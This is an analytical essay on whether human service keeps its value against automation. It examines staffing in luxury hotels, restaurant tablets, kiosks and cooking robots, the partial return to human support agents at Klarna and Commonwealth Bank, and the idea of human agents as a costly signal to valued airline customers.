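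The hotel could also succeed without showing that robots are profitable in ordinary hotels. Xiao Han of the tourism company told Newsgd that the aim was to turn the island from a transport hub into a destination for visitors, and robots are part of the attraction, as they were at Huis Ten Bosch. Pudu gets a showroom, so both companies may accept a loss on room rates that the owner of a roadside motel couldn't. Mira and Naomi expect projects like this one to serve mainly as testing grounds, and they expect the technologies that work to spread gradually to other hotels.

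The developers call the rooms high-end, which makes the plan odder. Expensive hotels usually advertise how many people will look after their guests.

### How many people luxury hotels employ

As a rough guide, a budget hotel employs one person for every four or five rooms, a full-service business hotel one for every two, and a luxury hotel one and a half or two people for each room. Some resorts have far more. Staffing also depends on wages, so a hotel in Bangkok can afford more staff than a similar one in Zurich.

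Luxury hotels have more staff per room in large part because they have more restaurants, larger rooms and a spa, and usually clean each room twice a day. Many of the extra staff work in the back of house, so a high ratio of staff to rooms is weak evidence that guests will pay more for personal attention.

A concierge's job is safer in an expensive hotel, much as a waiter's is in an expensive restaurant, because the wage is a smaller share of the bill. If a hotel with 105 occupied rooms staffs the concierge desk for 16 hours a day at 30 dollars an hour, the cost is about 4.60 dollars a room, which is 0.6% of an 800-dollar bill and 3.8% of a 120-dollar one. Unlike a waiter, a concierge doesn't have to serve every customer, so a luxury hotel can keep the desk even if few guests use it, provided the others like knowing it is there.

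Rating bodies give hotels another reason to keep human staff. The Hotelstars Union, through which some twenty European countries classify their hotels, has asked five-star hotels for a reception that is open around the clock, a concierge, a doorman or valet parking, and a personal greeting with flowers or a gift in the room. It has also asked for an evening turndown service and quick ironing. The first group of requirements mostly describes people, but turndown and ironing are results that a capable machine could in principle deliver without the hotel losing a star. Ratings therefore protect a few visible jobs more firmly than the many jobs in housekeeping and laundry.

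Official statistics do not separate luxury hotels from the rest, so their share of hotel jobs has to be estimated. The United States has roughly 5.6 million hotel rooms and a little under 2 million hotel workers, or about one worker for every three rooms. If luxury hotels have 3% of the rooms and 1.5 workers per room, they employ about 250,000 people, around 13% of the total. With 2% of rooms and one worker per room, the share would be 6%, and with 4% and two workers it would be 24%. In each case most hotel workers are employed elsewhere, so luxury hotels could keep all their staff while most hotel receptionist or cleaning jobs disappeared.

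### What hotel companies say about automation

Large hotel groups mostly present robots as help for their staff. National Geographic's *My robot concierge* reports that Marriott, Hilton and Wyndham have used delivery robots for room service and other routine tasks, to free employees for more complex dealings with guests. The groups' brands span many price levels. A robot in "a Marriott hotel" could be in a Ritz-Carlton or a much cheaper Fairfield, since Marriott runs both.

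A hotel that promises to free up staff can also employ fewer of them. If a robot makes 30 deliveries a day that would each have taken a person eight minutes, it saves four hours of work. A manager can have staff spend those hours on guests or cut them from the rota, and both fit the stated policy. Starbucks cut hours when it introduced its new counters. Only staffing figures for the same hotels before and after the robots arrived could show which choice hotel managers have made.

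Advisers to the industry expect luxury hotels to automate less. *Service robots revitalize GBA's hotel industry* (Zhou, 2025) quotes Zhou Tao, who heads the China hotels business of the property consultancy JLL. He said that mid-range and high-end hotels in southern China were installing intelligent equipment, while luxury hotels still made relatively little use of robots because their guests tend to be older and prefer human interaction. If he is right about age, the preference may fade as people who grew up with delivery robots grow older. Hoteliers and customers interviewed for Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *The Next Frontier in Hotel Service* also thought self-service technology, especially check-in kiosks, suited new, business-focused and non-luxury hotels better. But both groups agreed that innovative technology such as robots could be a selling point.

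Zhou's article reports a later study of 451 hotels by researchers at the same university. It found that every 1,000 tasks completed by robots were associated with increases of about 3.2% in occupancy and 167,900 yuan (nearly 24,000 dollars) in monthly revenue, or about 24 dollars per task. Few guests would pay that much to have a robot bring them a toothbrush, so a more likely explanation for much of the link is that fuller hotels have more guests asking for deliveries. The researchers also found that robots were a novelty to first-time users, while frequent travellers had come to see them as a basic necessity. Once guests expect robots, a hotel can't charge extra for them, though it may lose bookings if it has none.

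In some hotels, union contracts limit how managers can replace staff with machines. The Culinary Union, UNITE HERE's Las Vegas affiliate, won stronger terms on technology from the big casino hotels in 2023. Its contracts require advance notice of new technology that affects jobs, and workers who lose their jobs to it receive 2,000 dollars in severance for each year of service. A worker with ten years' service would receive 20,000 dollars, which the hotel would recover in less than six months if the machine saved it 45,000 dollars a year. Such terms make layoffs slower and easier on workers, but they would prevent only those replacements that were barely worth making.

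### Do luxury guests want to feel superior?

Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding and Mitigating the Robot Disadvantage in Luxury Services* that luxury hotels keep human staff because guests want to feel of higher status than whoever serves them. A robot can't provide that feeling because it has no social status that could be lower than theirs.

Ma and colleagues first analysed the text of reviews on a leading travel website, then carried out a field study at a hotel, and finally ran three randomised experiments. The reviews and the field study show how people behave with real services, but luxury and mainstream guests differ in many ways besides the price they pay. The experiments avoid that problem by changing only whether a business seems luxurious or mainstream.

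Their main finding is that customers' preference for robots relative to people is weaker in luxury services than in mainstream ones. For example, if mainstream guests rated robot service 6 out of 10 and human service 7, while luxury guests rated them 5 and 8, robots would trail people by one point in mainstream hotels and three in luxury ones. The finding concerns the two-point difference between those gaps. It would also hold if mainstream guests preferred robots and luxury guests had no preference. So it doesn't by itself show that luxury guests insist on people, or how much extra they would pay for them, which is what the hotel needs to know.

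Ma and colleagues tested their explanation with a mediation analysis and found that the wish for superior treatment statistically accounts for the effect of a luxury image on the preference for human staff. A known weakness of this method is that it can credit one motive with the effect of a related one. People who want deference may also expect flawless service and doubt that a robot can deliver it, and that doubt could explain the preference.

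A second result helps with that problem. The disadvantage of robots shrank when the luxury firm presented itself as committed to social equality. That message should weaken customers' wish to be above the staff, but it gives them no reason to think the robot has become better at its job. This makes the status explanation more convincing than the statistical analysis alone would.

The disadvantage also shrank when using robots carried high status. This weakens the hope that luxury hotels will be a refuge for workers. If guests want status, and a hotel can make a rare and expensive robot into a status symbol, they will pay extra for whatever is prestigious at the time, whether it is a person or a machine. For now, robots are common in mid-range Asian hotels, which probably makes a human butler more prestigious.

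*AI (vs. Human) Recommendation on Luxury Services* suggests a different motive. Across four studies, luxury customers felt less set apart from others when AI made the recommendations, and they became less willing to accept its suggestions when the service stressed its uniqueness. In this account, customers compare themselves with other customers, who might be getting much the same advice from the software, rather than with the waiter, as in Ma and colleagues' account. Both explanations could be true, in fine dining as much as in hotels, but they have different implications for jobs. Software that really did tailor its advice might satisfy guests who want to be different from other guests, but guests who want to outrank the staff still need human staff.

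People do not always prefer a human to handle expensive things. *Human or Robot?* examined 241,517 parcel deliveries at Chinese universities, where customers had chosen between a robot and a human courier. More valuable parcels went to robots slightly more often. The study's summary gives a 0.97% increase in the likelihood of robot delivery for a 1% rise in value, but that overstates the result about a hundredfold. In the underlying regression, doubling a parcel's value raises the chance of robot delivery by less than one percentage point. The customers were also mostly using a campus service, and a courier who hands over a box offers very little deference. The value of the parcel seems to matter much less than whether people are paying partly for the service itself.

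Even in hotels, much of the service may not be personal attention. Hotelschool The Hague ran an experiment in which guests could get information from either a person or a robot, with both available at the same time. The robot did as well as the human staff. The experiment had 200 participants, split evenly, and could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small preference for people. It also tested only one task, giving information. Telling a guest when breakfast starts involves about as little personal attention as any hotel service, and it is the sort of question that Churi, the in-room robot at Japan's Henn na Hotel, was supposed to answer.

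## Restaurants with tablets, kiosks and serving robots

In 2013 Chili's, a mid-priced American restaurant chain with table service, put tablets on the tables of 125 outlets so that diners could order and pay without a waiter. The United States still has about two million waiters, which Ozimek offers as evidence that customers want human service even where a machine could replace it. The tablet is a weak test of that claim because someone still has to bring the food. The number of waiters has also fallen further from its peak than Ozimek suggests. The most likely cause is takeaway, which removes the need for a waiter without using a robot.

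### What a tablet can't do

The Chili's tablet came from Ziosk, a company that grew out of a business-school exercise. In 2007 Jack Baum, a restaurant entrepreneur, asked students at Southern Methodist University in Texas for a quicker way to pay than waiting for the bill. The resulting device also takes orders, accepts coupons and offers games, and thousands of restaurants now use it. Ozimek concludes that, in theory, technology has been able to do a waiter's whole job for more than a decade.

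The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses* lists nine typical duties. A tablet can do three of them: take the order, pass it to the kitchen and collect the payment. It can help with two more by describing the dishes and letting diners ask for another drink. But it can't carry trays, clear plates, lay tables or make coffee, and someone has to check the customer's age if the restaurant serves alcohol.

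If ordering and payment take up a quarter of a waiter's shift, tablets would at best let three waiters do the work of four. In that case, most waiters would have kept their jobs after 2013 even if diners didn't care about human company.

Ozimek also describes a visit in 2025 to Olive Garden, another mid-priced chain. Diners could order and pay on a tablet at any point, yet a waiter greeted them, offered to take the order, checked on them during the meal and brought the bill. Ozimek takes this as a strong sign that waiters add value beyond the tablet. But a waiter who has to bring the food anyway can greet diners and ask about the order in little extra time. Olive Garden's choice shows that its managers think this contact is worth a minute or two of a waiter's time, but not that they would pay a waiter's wage for the contact alone.

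### A chain that added tablets and kept its waiters

Tan and Netessine (2017), in *At Your Service on the Table*, analysed more than 2.6 million transactions at a large chain of mid-priced restaurants that was among the first to install tablets. Some restaurants in the chain got tablets earlier than others, so the researchers could compare changes in restaurants that had just received them with changes over the same period in restaurants still waiting. If, for example, meals became eight minutes shorter in the first group and two minutes shorter in the second, the researchers would attribute a six-minute reduction to the tablets.

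In the published version of *At Your Service on the Table*, tablets raised the average bill by about 1% and shortened the meal by about 10%, so sales per minute rose by about 11%. The time saving is the firmer result, because the 2017 draft had almost the same estimate for it but put the increase in the bill at nearly 3%.

A meal that took 60 minutes would take about 54. When people are queuing, the restaurant can seat roughly one extra party for every nine. The faster meal brings in no extra customers at quiet times, so the restaurant gains only a slightly larger bill.

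The study also found that the tablets did not change staffing levels, but the chain never tried to do without waiters. The tablets could have handled every order, yet the chain required waiters to take the food order and the first alcoholic drink. Managers saw taking the order in person as part of a personal service, which included helping people with allergies, and waiters had to check ages. Diners used the tablets mainly to reorder drinks, pay by card and play games for 99 cents. The finding therefore applies to a firm that uses tablets to help waiters, and doesn't show how diners would react if waiters stopped coming to the table. It also covers only staff per restaurant, so the number of waiters per meal would still fall if the same waiters served more parties each evening.

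Tablets helped weaker waiters more than strong ones, perhaps because good waiters already notice when someone wants another drink. If so, tablets can do some of the work that makes a good waiter valuable.

In *The Influence of Table Top Technology in Full-service Restaurants*, Alex Susskind and Benjamin Curry also found that meals were shorter at a mid-priced chain with tablets. Waiters there needed less time to serve diners who ordered or paid on the device. Diners who ordered a meal on it also tended to spend more, although people who choose to order on a screen may already differ from other diners. Curry worked for E la Carte, which had developed such a tablet, according to eHotelier's *Substantial benefits from tabletop ordering technology*.

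### How many waiters are left

Estimates of the number of American waiters differ by half a million, mainly because some count jobs and others count people. A waiter who works lunches at one restaurant and dinners at another counts as two jobs but one person. Ozimek's figure of 1.9 million counts people, using the Census Bureau's household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own household survey gives 1.75 million for 2025 (*Employed people by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*).

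The job counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current *Waiters and Waitresses* page, an earlier edition of that page (for 2010), a copy of the Bureau's outlook titled *Job Outlook for Waiters and Waitresses* (for 2016), and the Bureau's employer surveys of May 2021 and May 2023. The 2019 figure of about 2.61 million jobs is an estimate, calculated from the Bureau's pre-pandemic forecast of 2.71 million jobs in 2029 (*Waiters and waitresses, projected employment levels in target year*) and the 3.7% growth rate behind that forecast (*Projected percent change in employment, by selected food and drink services occupations*). The counts of people come from Data USA's *Waiters & waitresses* and the Census Bureau's *National Waitstaff Day* (2023).

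| Year | Waiter jobs | People working as waiters |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.26 million | |
| 2014 | | 2.16 million |
| 2016 | 2.60 million | |
| 2019 | about 2.61 million | about 2.1 million |
| 2021 | 1.80 million | |
| 2023 | 2.24 million | |
| 2024 | | 1.85 million |
| 2025 | 2.28 million | |
| 2035 (projected) | 2.33 million | |

The number of waiter jobs in the United States peaked in 2019 and was about 13% lower by 2025. The number of people working as waiters fell by 14% between 2014 and 2024. Ozimek's phrase "slightly below the historical peak" therefore understates the decline. Waiters also make up a smaller share of American employment, since there are about as many waiter jobs as in 2010 while total employment has grown by about a sixth.

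The timing of the job losses doesn't fit tablets as the cause, though. Waiter jobs grew by around 350,000 between 2010 and 2019, as tablets spread, then collapsed in the pandemic and only partly recovered. In 2016 the Bureau expected 7% growth by 2026, to nearly 2.8 million jobs. The 2025 count is close to the 2.28 million the Bureau had projected for 2029 in the harsher of two pandemic scenarios.

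Ozimek cites an official forecast of a 1% fall in waiter jobs over ten years, but the Bureau has since replaced it. In August 2026 it projected that waiter jobs would grow by 2%, or 46,500, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau expects self-service technology and takeaway to reduce the need for waiters, but not enough to offset growing demand.

It also expects about 423,100 openings for waiters each year, equal to almost one in five waiter jobs, nearly all to replace people who leave. A restaurant that wants fewer waiters can therefore leave those openings unfilled, so automation could eliminate many of these jobs without layoffs.

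### Kiosks in fast food

An ordering machine can replace more of the front-of-house work in a fast-food restaurant, where customers carry their own trays and cashiers mostly take orders and money. According to Restaurant Business' *Restaurants are employing more cooks fewer servers*, there were 17% fewer fast-food and counter workers in 2022 than in 2019, despite strong sales.

The National Restaurant Association's *Total restaurant industry jobs* (2026) reports that quick-service and fast-casual restaurants, which mostly serve at a counter, had 67,000 more jobs in October 2026 than in February 2020, a rise of 2%. If kiosks had caused most of the earlier fall, jobs should not have recovered as more restaurants installed them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one counts a single occupation and this one counts everyone on the payroll, including cooks. Still,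 a post-pandemic shortage of workers explains a temporary fall better than kiosks do. National totals can't show how many people the same restaurants would have employed without kiosks, and sales may have grown faster than staff.

Kiosks can also create work. Suppose a restaurant takes 600 orders a day at 10 dollars each, and a cashier needs 45 seconds per order. Moving half the orders to kiosks saves 3.75 hours of cashier time. Chains have often reported that people spend more on a screen, where nobody is waiting behind them. If kiosk customers spend 10% more, the kitchen has to produce another 300 dollars' worth of food. At the typical fast-food labour cost of about 32% of sales, that would pay for nearly five hours of work at 20 dollars an hour. Even if the extra food takes half the usual labour, it adds 2.4 hours of kitchen work, offsetting most of the cashier time saved.

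When McDonald's installed kiosks in its American restaurants in the late 2010s, staff also began carrying orders to customers' tables. The jobs that survive in such restaurants involve less time at the till and more in the kitchen or on the floor, and customers may have less contact with staff than before.

### Why expensive restaurants have more staff

California Insider's *Restaurant hiring continues to lag behind pre pandemic levels* includes an industry comment that quick-service restaurants adapt to technology faster than fine dining, and that casual restaurants are just starting. Chili's started earlier, but the general pattern is right. Fast-food customers increasingly order on a screen, casual diners often have both a screen and a waiter, and fine-dining guests usually have several people looking after them.

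Much of this pattern is due to the size of the bill. The table below applies the National Restaurant Association's median labour costs to three made-up meals, with assumed hourly costs.

| | Fast food | Casual chain | Fine dining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per guest | 12 dollars | 30 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Labour share of sales | 31.7% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Labour cost per guest | 3.80 dollars | 10.95 dollars | 73 dollars |
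| Cost of an hour's work | 20 dollars | 20 dollars | 35 dollars |
| Staff time per guest | 11 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Labour takes up nearly the same share of the bill in fast food and fine dining, but the fine-dining guest gets eleven times as much staff time. The real gap may be wider, because expensive restaurants often spend more than the median on staff. The figure overstates how much attention guests receive at the table, since it includes the time of cooks, who do much of the work in an elaborate meal.

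Ozimek's list of what the front-of-house staff do includes pulling out chairs, cleaning the table between courses, pushing cheese and dessert trolleys and advising on wine. He once visited a restaurant, rated five diamonds by the American Automobile Association, where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name, even on a first visit. If the two cost 300 dollars an evening and the restaurant has 80 guests, the greeting costs 3.75 dollars a guest. That is under 2% of a 200-dollar bill, but would be nearly a third of a fast-food customer's. As with concierges in luxury hotels, the restaurant may keep the greeting even if guests don't value it very much.

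Schama (2026), in *Could AI make hospitality more valuable than you think?*, argues that people go to restaurants for company, atmosphere, celebration and the pleasure of being looked after, and that they will still want to gather even as machines take over more service tasks. Of these, only being looked after clearly depends on the staff, since most diners bring their own company and a couple could happily celebrate an anniversary while a robot brought the plates. Schama's argument therefore gives better reasons to expect restaurants to survive than to expect waiters to keep their jobs.

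Fine dining is also too small to preserve the occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the best-paid tenth of waiters, about 230,000 people, earn more than $31.12 an hour including tips. Even if that whole group worked in fine dining, the other nine in ten waiters would work elsewhere. Many well-paid waiters earn their tips in busy, ordinary restaurants.

### Robots that carry and cook

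Restaurants that take orders by tablet can also use robots to carry the food. Skylark, which owns Japan's Gusto family restaurants, had installed about 3,000 of them by the end of 2022, mostly cat-faced BellaBots made by Pudu. The robot stops beside the table and diners lift the plates off its shelves, which saves staff the walk. Haidilao, a Chinese hotpot chain known for personal service such as free manicures for waiting customers, saw no conflict in also using robots to carry dishes.

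Earlier serving robots were worse. In 2016, restaurants in Guangzhou, in southern China, stopped using robot waiters that spilled soup and kept breaking down. The first Henn na Hotel similarly stopped using the robot dolls in its bedrooms.

*Robot-run noodle shop begins trial in Beijing* (Tao, 2026) describes a restaurant where diners order through a QR code, machines make and boil the noodles and add the toppings, and a robotic arm passes the bowl to a delivery robot. The process takes a little over three minutes. A bowl costs 16 to 19 yuan ($2.40 to $2.80), no more than at ordinary restaurants nearby. The shop covers 400 square metres, but only one or two people work there during service, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing's robot noodle restaurant begins trial* (2026).

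The staff load the flour, water, sauces and broth, clear the tables and portion out the drinks. The company plans to automate the last two tasks next. The menu has only three noodle dishes, which makes the cooking much easier to automate. On the trial's first day, the customers were more than 130 employees of the company that built the restaurant, so it was still unclear how the public would respond.

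Cooking robots have spread faster. The usual machine is a heated drum or wok that adds ingredients and stirs them according to a stored recipe. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes one in Changsha that makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes. *销量飙涨超200%！这个百亿风口，越“炒”越旺*, a report by 刘 and 李 (2026) for the finance channel of Chinese state television, gives a penetration rate of 30% in Chinese fast-food chains and mass-market sit-down restaurants. The figure comes from the China Hospitality Association, a trade body. Other outlets repeated it, including 人民網日本語版 in *中国の炒め調理ロボット市場、2030年に117億元突破へ メーカーの販売台数は200％超増* (2026).

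None of these reports defines penetration. It could mean the share of restaurants with at least one robot, or the share of companies that use one anywhere. It almost certainly doesn't mean that robots cook 30% of the dishes. 中财网's *炒菜机器人加速落地 餐饮降本增效新引擎* (2026), an item from a Chinese investor news service, puts the market at 3.81 billion yuan in 2025. At 40,000 yuan a machine, that is about 95,000 robots that year, too few to equip much of a country with millions of restaurants. The 30% figure makes more sense for chains than for small independent restaurants. The sales growth of more than 200% that 刘 and 李 report comes from only one manufacturer.

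The same investor item reports that the fast-food chain Bawan has robots in more than 1,000 outlets, and that an outlet with three robots recovers their cost in about 8.4 months. If each robot costs 40,000 to 50,000 yuan, the outlet must save 14,000 to 18,000 yuan a month, roughly the pay of two cooks. The payback estimate comes from analysts promoting the investment, but it gives an idea of the jobs at stake.

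Some of those jobs would have stayed empty. The item puts China's shortage of cooks at three million, and a buyer from Jiangxi province told 刘 and 李 that cooks were hard to find. He thought the robot reached about 80% of a head chef's standard and meant to buy one to test. In that situation, the alternative to a robot is a vacancy or factory-made food that staff only reheat. RFID世界网's anonymous article *炒菜机器人渗透率已达30%* (2026) emphasizes the second alternative and describes chains that send washed and chopped raw ingredients to their outlets for robots to fry. A chain that switches from reheating to robots loses no cooks, because its outlets had none.

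According to the anonymous article, the robots cook standard home-style dishes well but have trouble with delicate ones, such as quick-fried kidney, where an experienced cook adjusts to the moisture of the ingredients and the heat of the pan. Newer machines monitor the food with cameras and adjust the heat, which may narrow that gap. For now, cooking machines, like ordering machines, are most common where meals are cheap.

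刘 and 李 also visited a school canteen in Guangzhou where three robots make lunch for nearly 1,000 people in three hours, and one worker can run several machines. By hand, a batch for 50 took nine or ten minutes of heavy stirring. Twenty such batches would also take about three hours, so for a single dish the robots are no faster than one cook at one wok. However, they can make several dishes at once and spare the cook the stirring. Many students didn't know that a robot had cooked their lunch, as one would expect of back-of-house work.

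The association's vice-president, Jin Yong, expects the robots to create jobs such as digital recipe designer. One laboratory in Shenzhen already tests 500 or 600 dishes a year. But a chain can copy each recipe to all its machines, so a few designers can serve thousands of kitchens.

### An automated restaurant that closed

Eatsa opened in San Francisco in 2015. Customers ordered quinoa bowls on a tablet and collected them from glass-fronted compartments, while the cooks worked hidden behind the wall. In 2017 the company closed its outlets in other cities and said it had expanded too quickly. It closed the last two in 2019, renamed itself Brightloom and turned to selling ordering technology to other restaurant companies, with Starbucks as a shareholder.

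The closure of Eatsa's restaurants is weak evidence that customers missed human service. Eatsa competed with lunch counters, where customers have little contact with staff beyond paying, and it sold a narrow menu in cities with high rents. Its owners evidently thought the software was worth more than the restaurants. A restaurant company can fail while its automation spreads to its rivals, so the number of failed robot restaurants is a poor guide to the future of waiters.

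### Customers who give up table service

Takeaway removes more of the waiter's job than any of these machines do. Nobody greets the customer, carries the plates, refills the glasses or clears the table, and the kitchen does as much cooking as before. If a restaurant serves 200 meals a day with ten waiters and ten other workers, and 30 of those meals become takeaway, it needs about 8.5 waiters. Meals per worker rise by 8%, although the restaurant has bought no equipment.

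*Restaurants are employing more cooks fewer servers* reports that between 2019 and 2022 the number of cooks in the United States rose by more than 100,000 while the number of waiters fell by 18%, and connects the change with takeaway and delivery. Tablets alone are an unlikely explanation, because they give a restaurant little reason to hire more cooks.

The National Restaurant Association reports that full-service restaurants had 164,000 fewer jobs in October 2026 than in February 2020, a fall of 3%. Waiter jobs fell by about 13% between 2019 and 2025. Most waiters work in full-service restaurants, so most of that decline must come from waiters making up a smaller share of those restaurants' staff, and only a small part from the restaurants shrinking. Output per hour at full-service restaurants has also jumped recently, which is consistent with selling more meals per worker on the floor.

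Goolsbee and colleagues found a rise in very short visits to fast-food restaurants. If the total number of visits stayed the same, longer visits fell by at least a fifth. Fast-food restaurants have few waiters, but shorter visits still mean fewer tables to wipe and less floor to clean. For full-service restaurants, the mix of jobs is better evidence.

An American diner usually tips the waiter four or five dollars on a 25-dollar meal, and collecting the food as takeaway saves most of that. But delivery often costs more than the tip would have, so many people are paying extra to eat at home, even though they may like waiters. Americans gave up a good deal of table service while average incomes were growing, which is a problem for the idea that demand for human service rises with income. Part of the waiter's work also moves to couriers, whose jobs don't appear in restaurant payrolls.

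Job growth has been strongest in places without waiters. Coffee, doughnut and ice-cream shops had 222,000 (28%) more jobs in October 2026 than before the pandemic, according to the National Restaurant Association. At most of these shops, as at Starbucks, staff make the product and hand it to the customer.

Table service has recently regained some jobs. Full-service restaurants added 60,000 in the year to October 2026, compared with 42,000 in all the limited-service segments together. But restaurants and bars as a whole lost 21,600 jobs in November, their fifth decline in six months. The association attributes the weakness both to employers who want fewer staff and to a shortage of applicants. If the Bureau's projection is right, the United States will have about 10% fewer waiter jobs in 2035 than in 2016.

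## Phone and chat support: companies that brought people back

Customer support is mostly talking and looking things up, so software could in principle do the whole job, whereas a restaurant that takes orders by tablet still needs someone to carry the plates. The Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both gave support work to AI and then at least partly reversed course. The bank had misjudged how much work was left for people, and Klarna's workforce kept shrinking after its reversal.

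### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna lets shoppers pay in instalments, and many of its customers ask simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's support chats (Klarna, 2024). By Klarna's account, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and settled queries in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit.

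In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with "lower quality". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring freelance support agents, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the freelancers would work much as Uber drivers do and would replace the outsourced human agents. Klarna still had a few thousand of those agents, so it had never come close to running support without people.

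Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has given different reasons for bringing people back. One was that the AI assistant gave poorer service, in which case Klarna should need fewer people as the software improves. He also said that customers should know they can always reach a human, which is a reason to have someone available even if few customers ask. A month later, *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) quoted him as saying that people "crave human connection". Only this last explanation describes a human premium.

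Klarna's workforce kept falling throughout. The figures below come from Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) and Edgecliffe-Johnson, and the forecast comes from CX Dive.

| Date | Klarna employees |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,527 |
| 2024 | 3,800 |
| June 2025 | 3,422 |
| Later in 2025 | about 2,907 |
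| 2030 (Siemiatkowski's forecast) | under 2,000 |

Klarna lost about 500 more employees in the months after it announced the return to human agents. Siemiatkowski admits he had hired too many people, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. The table also leaves out most of the support jobs. The 700 agents worked for outsourcing companies, so Klarna's headcount didn't include them, and it wouldn't include freelancers either. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that nobody had lost a job, because the outsourcers moved those agents to other clients. He may be right about those agents, but the outsourcers could still have hired fewer new ones.

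Klarna raised the average pay of its remaining employees by nearly 60%. Klarna (2026) reported that headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 and revenue had risen by 104%. Together, these figures imply that the total wage bill fell by 15 to 20% and that wages fell to about two-fifths of their previous share of revenue.

### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was handling some calls. According to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025), these were half of the 90 jobs it planned to cut. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* gives the bank's estimate that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

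The Finance Sector Union called the bank's account an "outright lie". It said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank backed down.

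Even the bank's own estimate of 2,000 fewer calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took 51 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours a week, the work of nine people, or perhaps a dozen allowing for the time agents spend waiting between calls. The bot might also have shortened the calls that staff still took, but it would have needed to save a great deal of time that way to account for the other jobs.

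The bank admitted its error to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. In Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. The dispute was about how many calls remained, so it is weak evidence of whether customers would rather talk to a person. It does show that a union can get layoffs reversed when it knows more about the workload than head office does and can take that information to a tribunal.

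The bank employs roughly 50,000 people, so 45 jobs are too few to show up in its total staffing. The dispute continued, and ahead of another hearing on 25 August the Finance Sector Union was asking members for accounts of heavier workloads and of jobs lost to AI or moved abroad.

### Paying to reach a person

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that Siemiatkowski now wants AI to provide basic support and people to provide a "VIP" service. Klarna recruits its keenest customers to work part-time in the VIP service, and Siemiatkowski says satisfaction scores are "through the roof", but he gave no figures. The scores would also be hard to compare with the AI assistant's, because the assistant gets the easy questions.

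He compares human support to handmade furniture, which people came to appreciate more once factories made cheap furniture. ITPro interprets his remarks to mean a two-tier service without mass rehiring. The furniture comparison fits that reading, since few craftsmen remained.

Klarna may have a financial reason to offer two tiers of support. Its expected gain of 40 million dollars comes to about 1.50 dollars for each conversation the assistant handles. If a customer contacts support twice a year, human agents would cost Klarna about 3 dollars more. That is 10% of the 30 dollars a year that Klarna earns from an average customer, but under 3% of the 107 dollars it earns from one who also uses its banking services. As with waiters in expensive restaurants, Klarna could sensibly offer its best customers human support even if they cared no more about human contact than anyone else.

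*The Human Premium*, a newsletter essay, argues that companies should go further and treat support staff as a product, by hiring better people, paying them more and charging customers for access to them. The essay distinguishes workers who are only the interface to a service from workers whose presence is part of what people buy. For example, customers said they valued bank tellers and travel agents, but many switched to cash machines and booking sites.

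Most support agents seem to be the interface to a service, since people usually call to get a problem fixed. Customers who pay for a human agent may be paying for a shorter queue or for someone with the authority to waive a fee, and a machine with the same authority would do as well. Klarna also can't easily charge for a human agent while promising one to everyone who asks, unless paying customers get through faster.

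### The airline's costly signal

The economist David Deming has a different explanation for why companies reserve people for their best customers. He notes that the higher a traveller's status with an airline, the more likely a human is to answer when they call to change a flight, even though AI is much better at complicated rerouting. Deming thinks airlines do this because a person costs more, and the expense shows customers that the airline values them.

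Economists call this a costly signal: an action that is worth its cost only if some hidden fact is true, so that other people can infer the fact from the action. Any airline can tell every passenger that it values them, because saying so is free. Giving a passenger a human agent is worth it only when

p × V > c

Here c is the extra cost of a human agent, V is the margin the airline expects from a passenger who stays loyal, and p is how much providing the agent raises the chance that they do. Suppose the agent costs 8 dollars more per call and raises that chance by one percentage point. For a frequent flyer worth 5,000 dollars, providing the agent is worth 50 dollars, so the airline should do it. For an occasional passenger worth 200 dollars, it is worth only 2 dollars, less than the agent's extra cost. A frequent flyer who reaches a person can therefore conclude that the airline wants to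 keep them, even if the person does nothing that software couldn't.

The signal could break in two ways. If cheap labour abroad brought the extra cost of a human agent below 2 dollars, the airline would gain by giving everyone one, and reaching a person would no longer distinguish any passenger from the rest. If software became indistinguishable from a person, the airline could fake the signal for pennies, and passengers who suspected this would stop believing it. A law requiring companies to disclose their use of AI would help preserve the signal.

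The customer must also be willing to accept slower service. Someone stranded at an airport at midnight would rather use software that finds a seat in a minute than a person who takes twenty. The airline could have the software search while the agent talks, much as Starbucks plans to do in its drive-thrus.

When a company charges customers to speak to a person, the service also stops being a sign that the company values them. A passenger who pays an airline 10 dollars to speak to someone learns nothing about what the airline thinks of them, because anyone with 10 dollars gets the same treatment. A paid tier at Klarna would therefore have to depend on customers wanting to speak to a person for other reasons.

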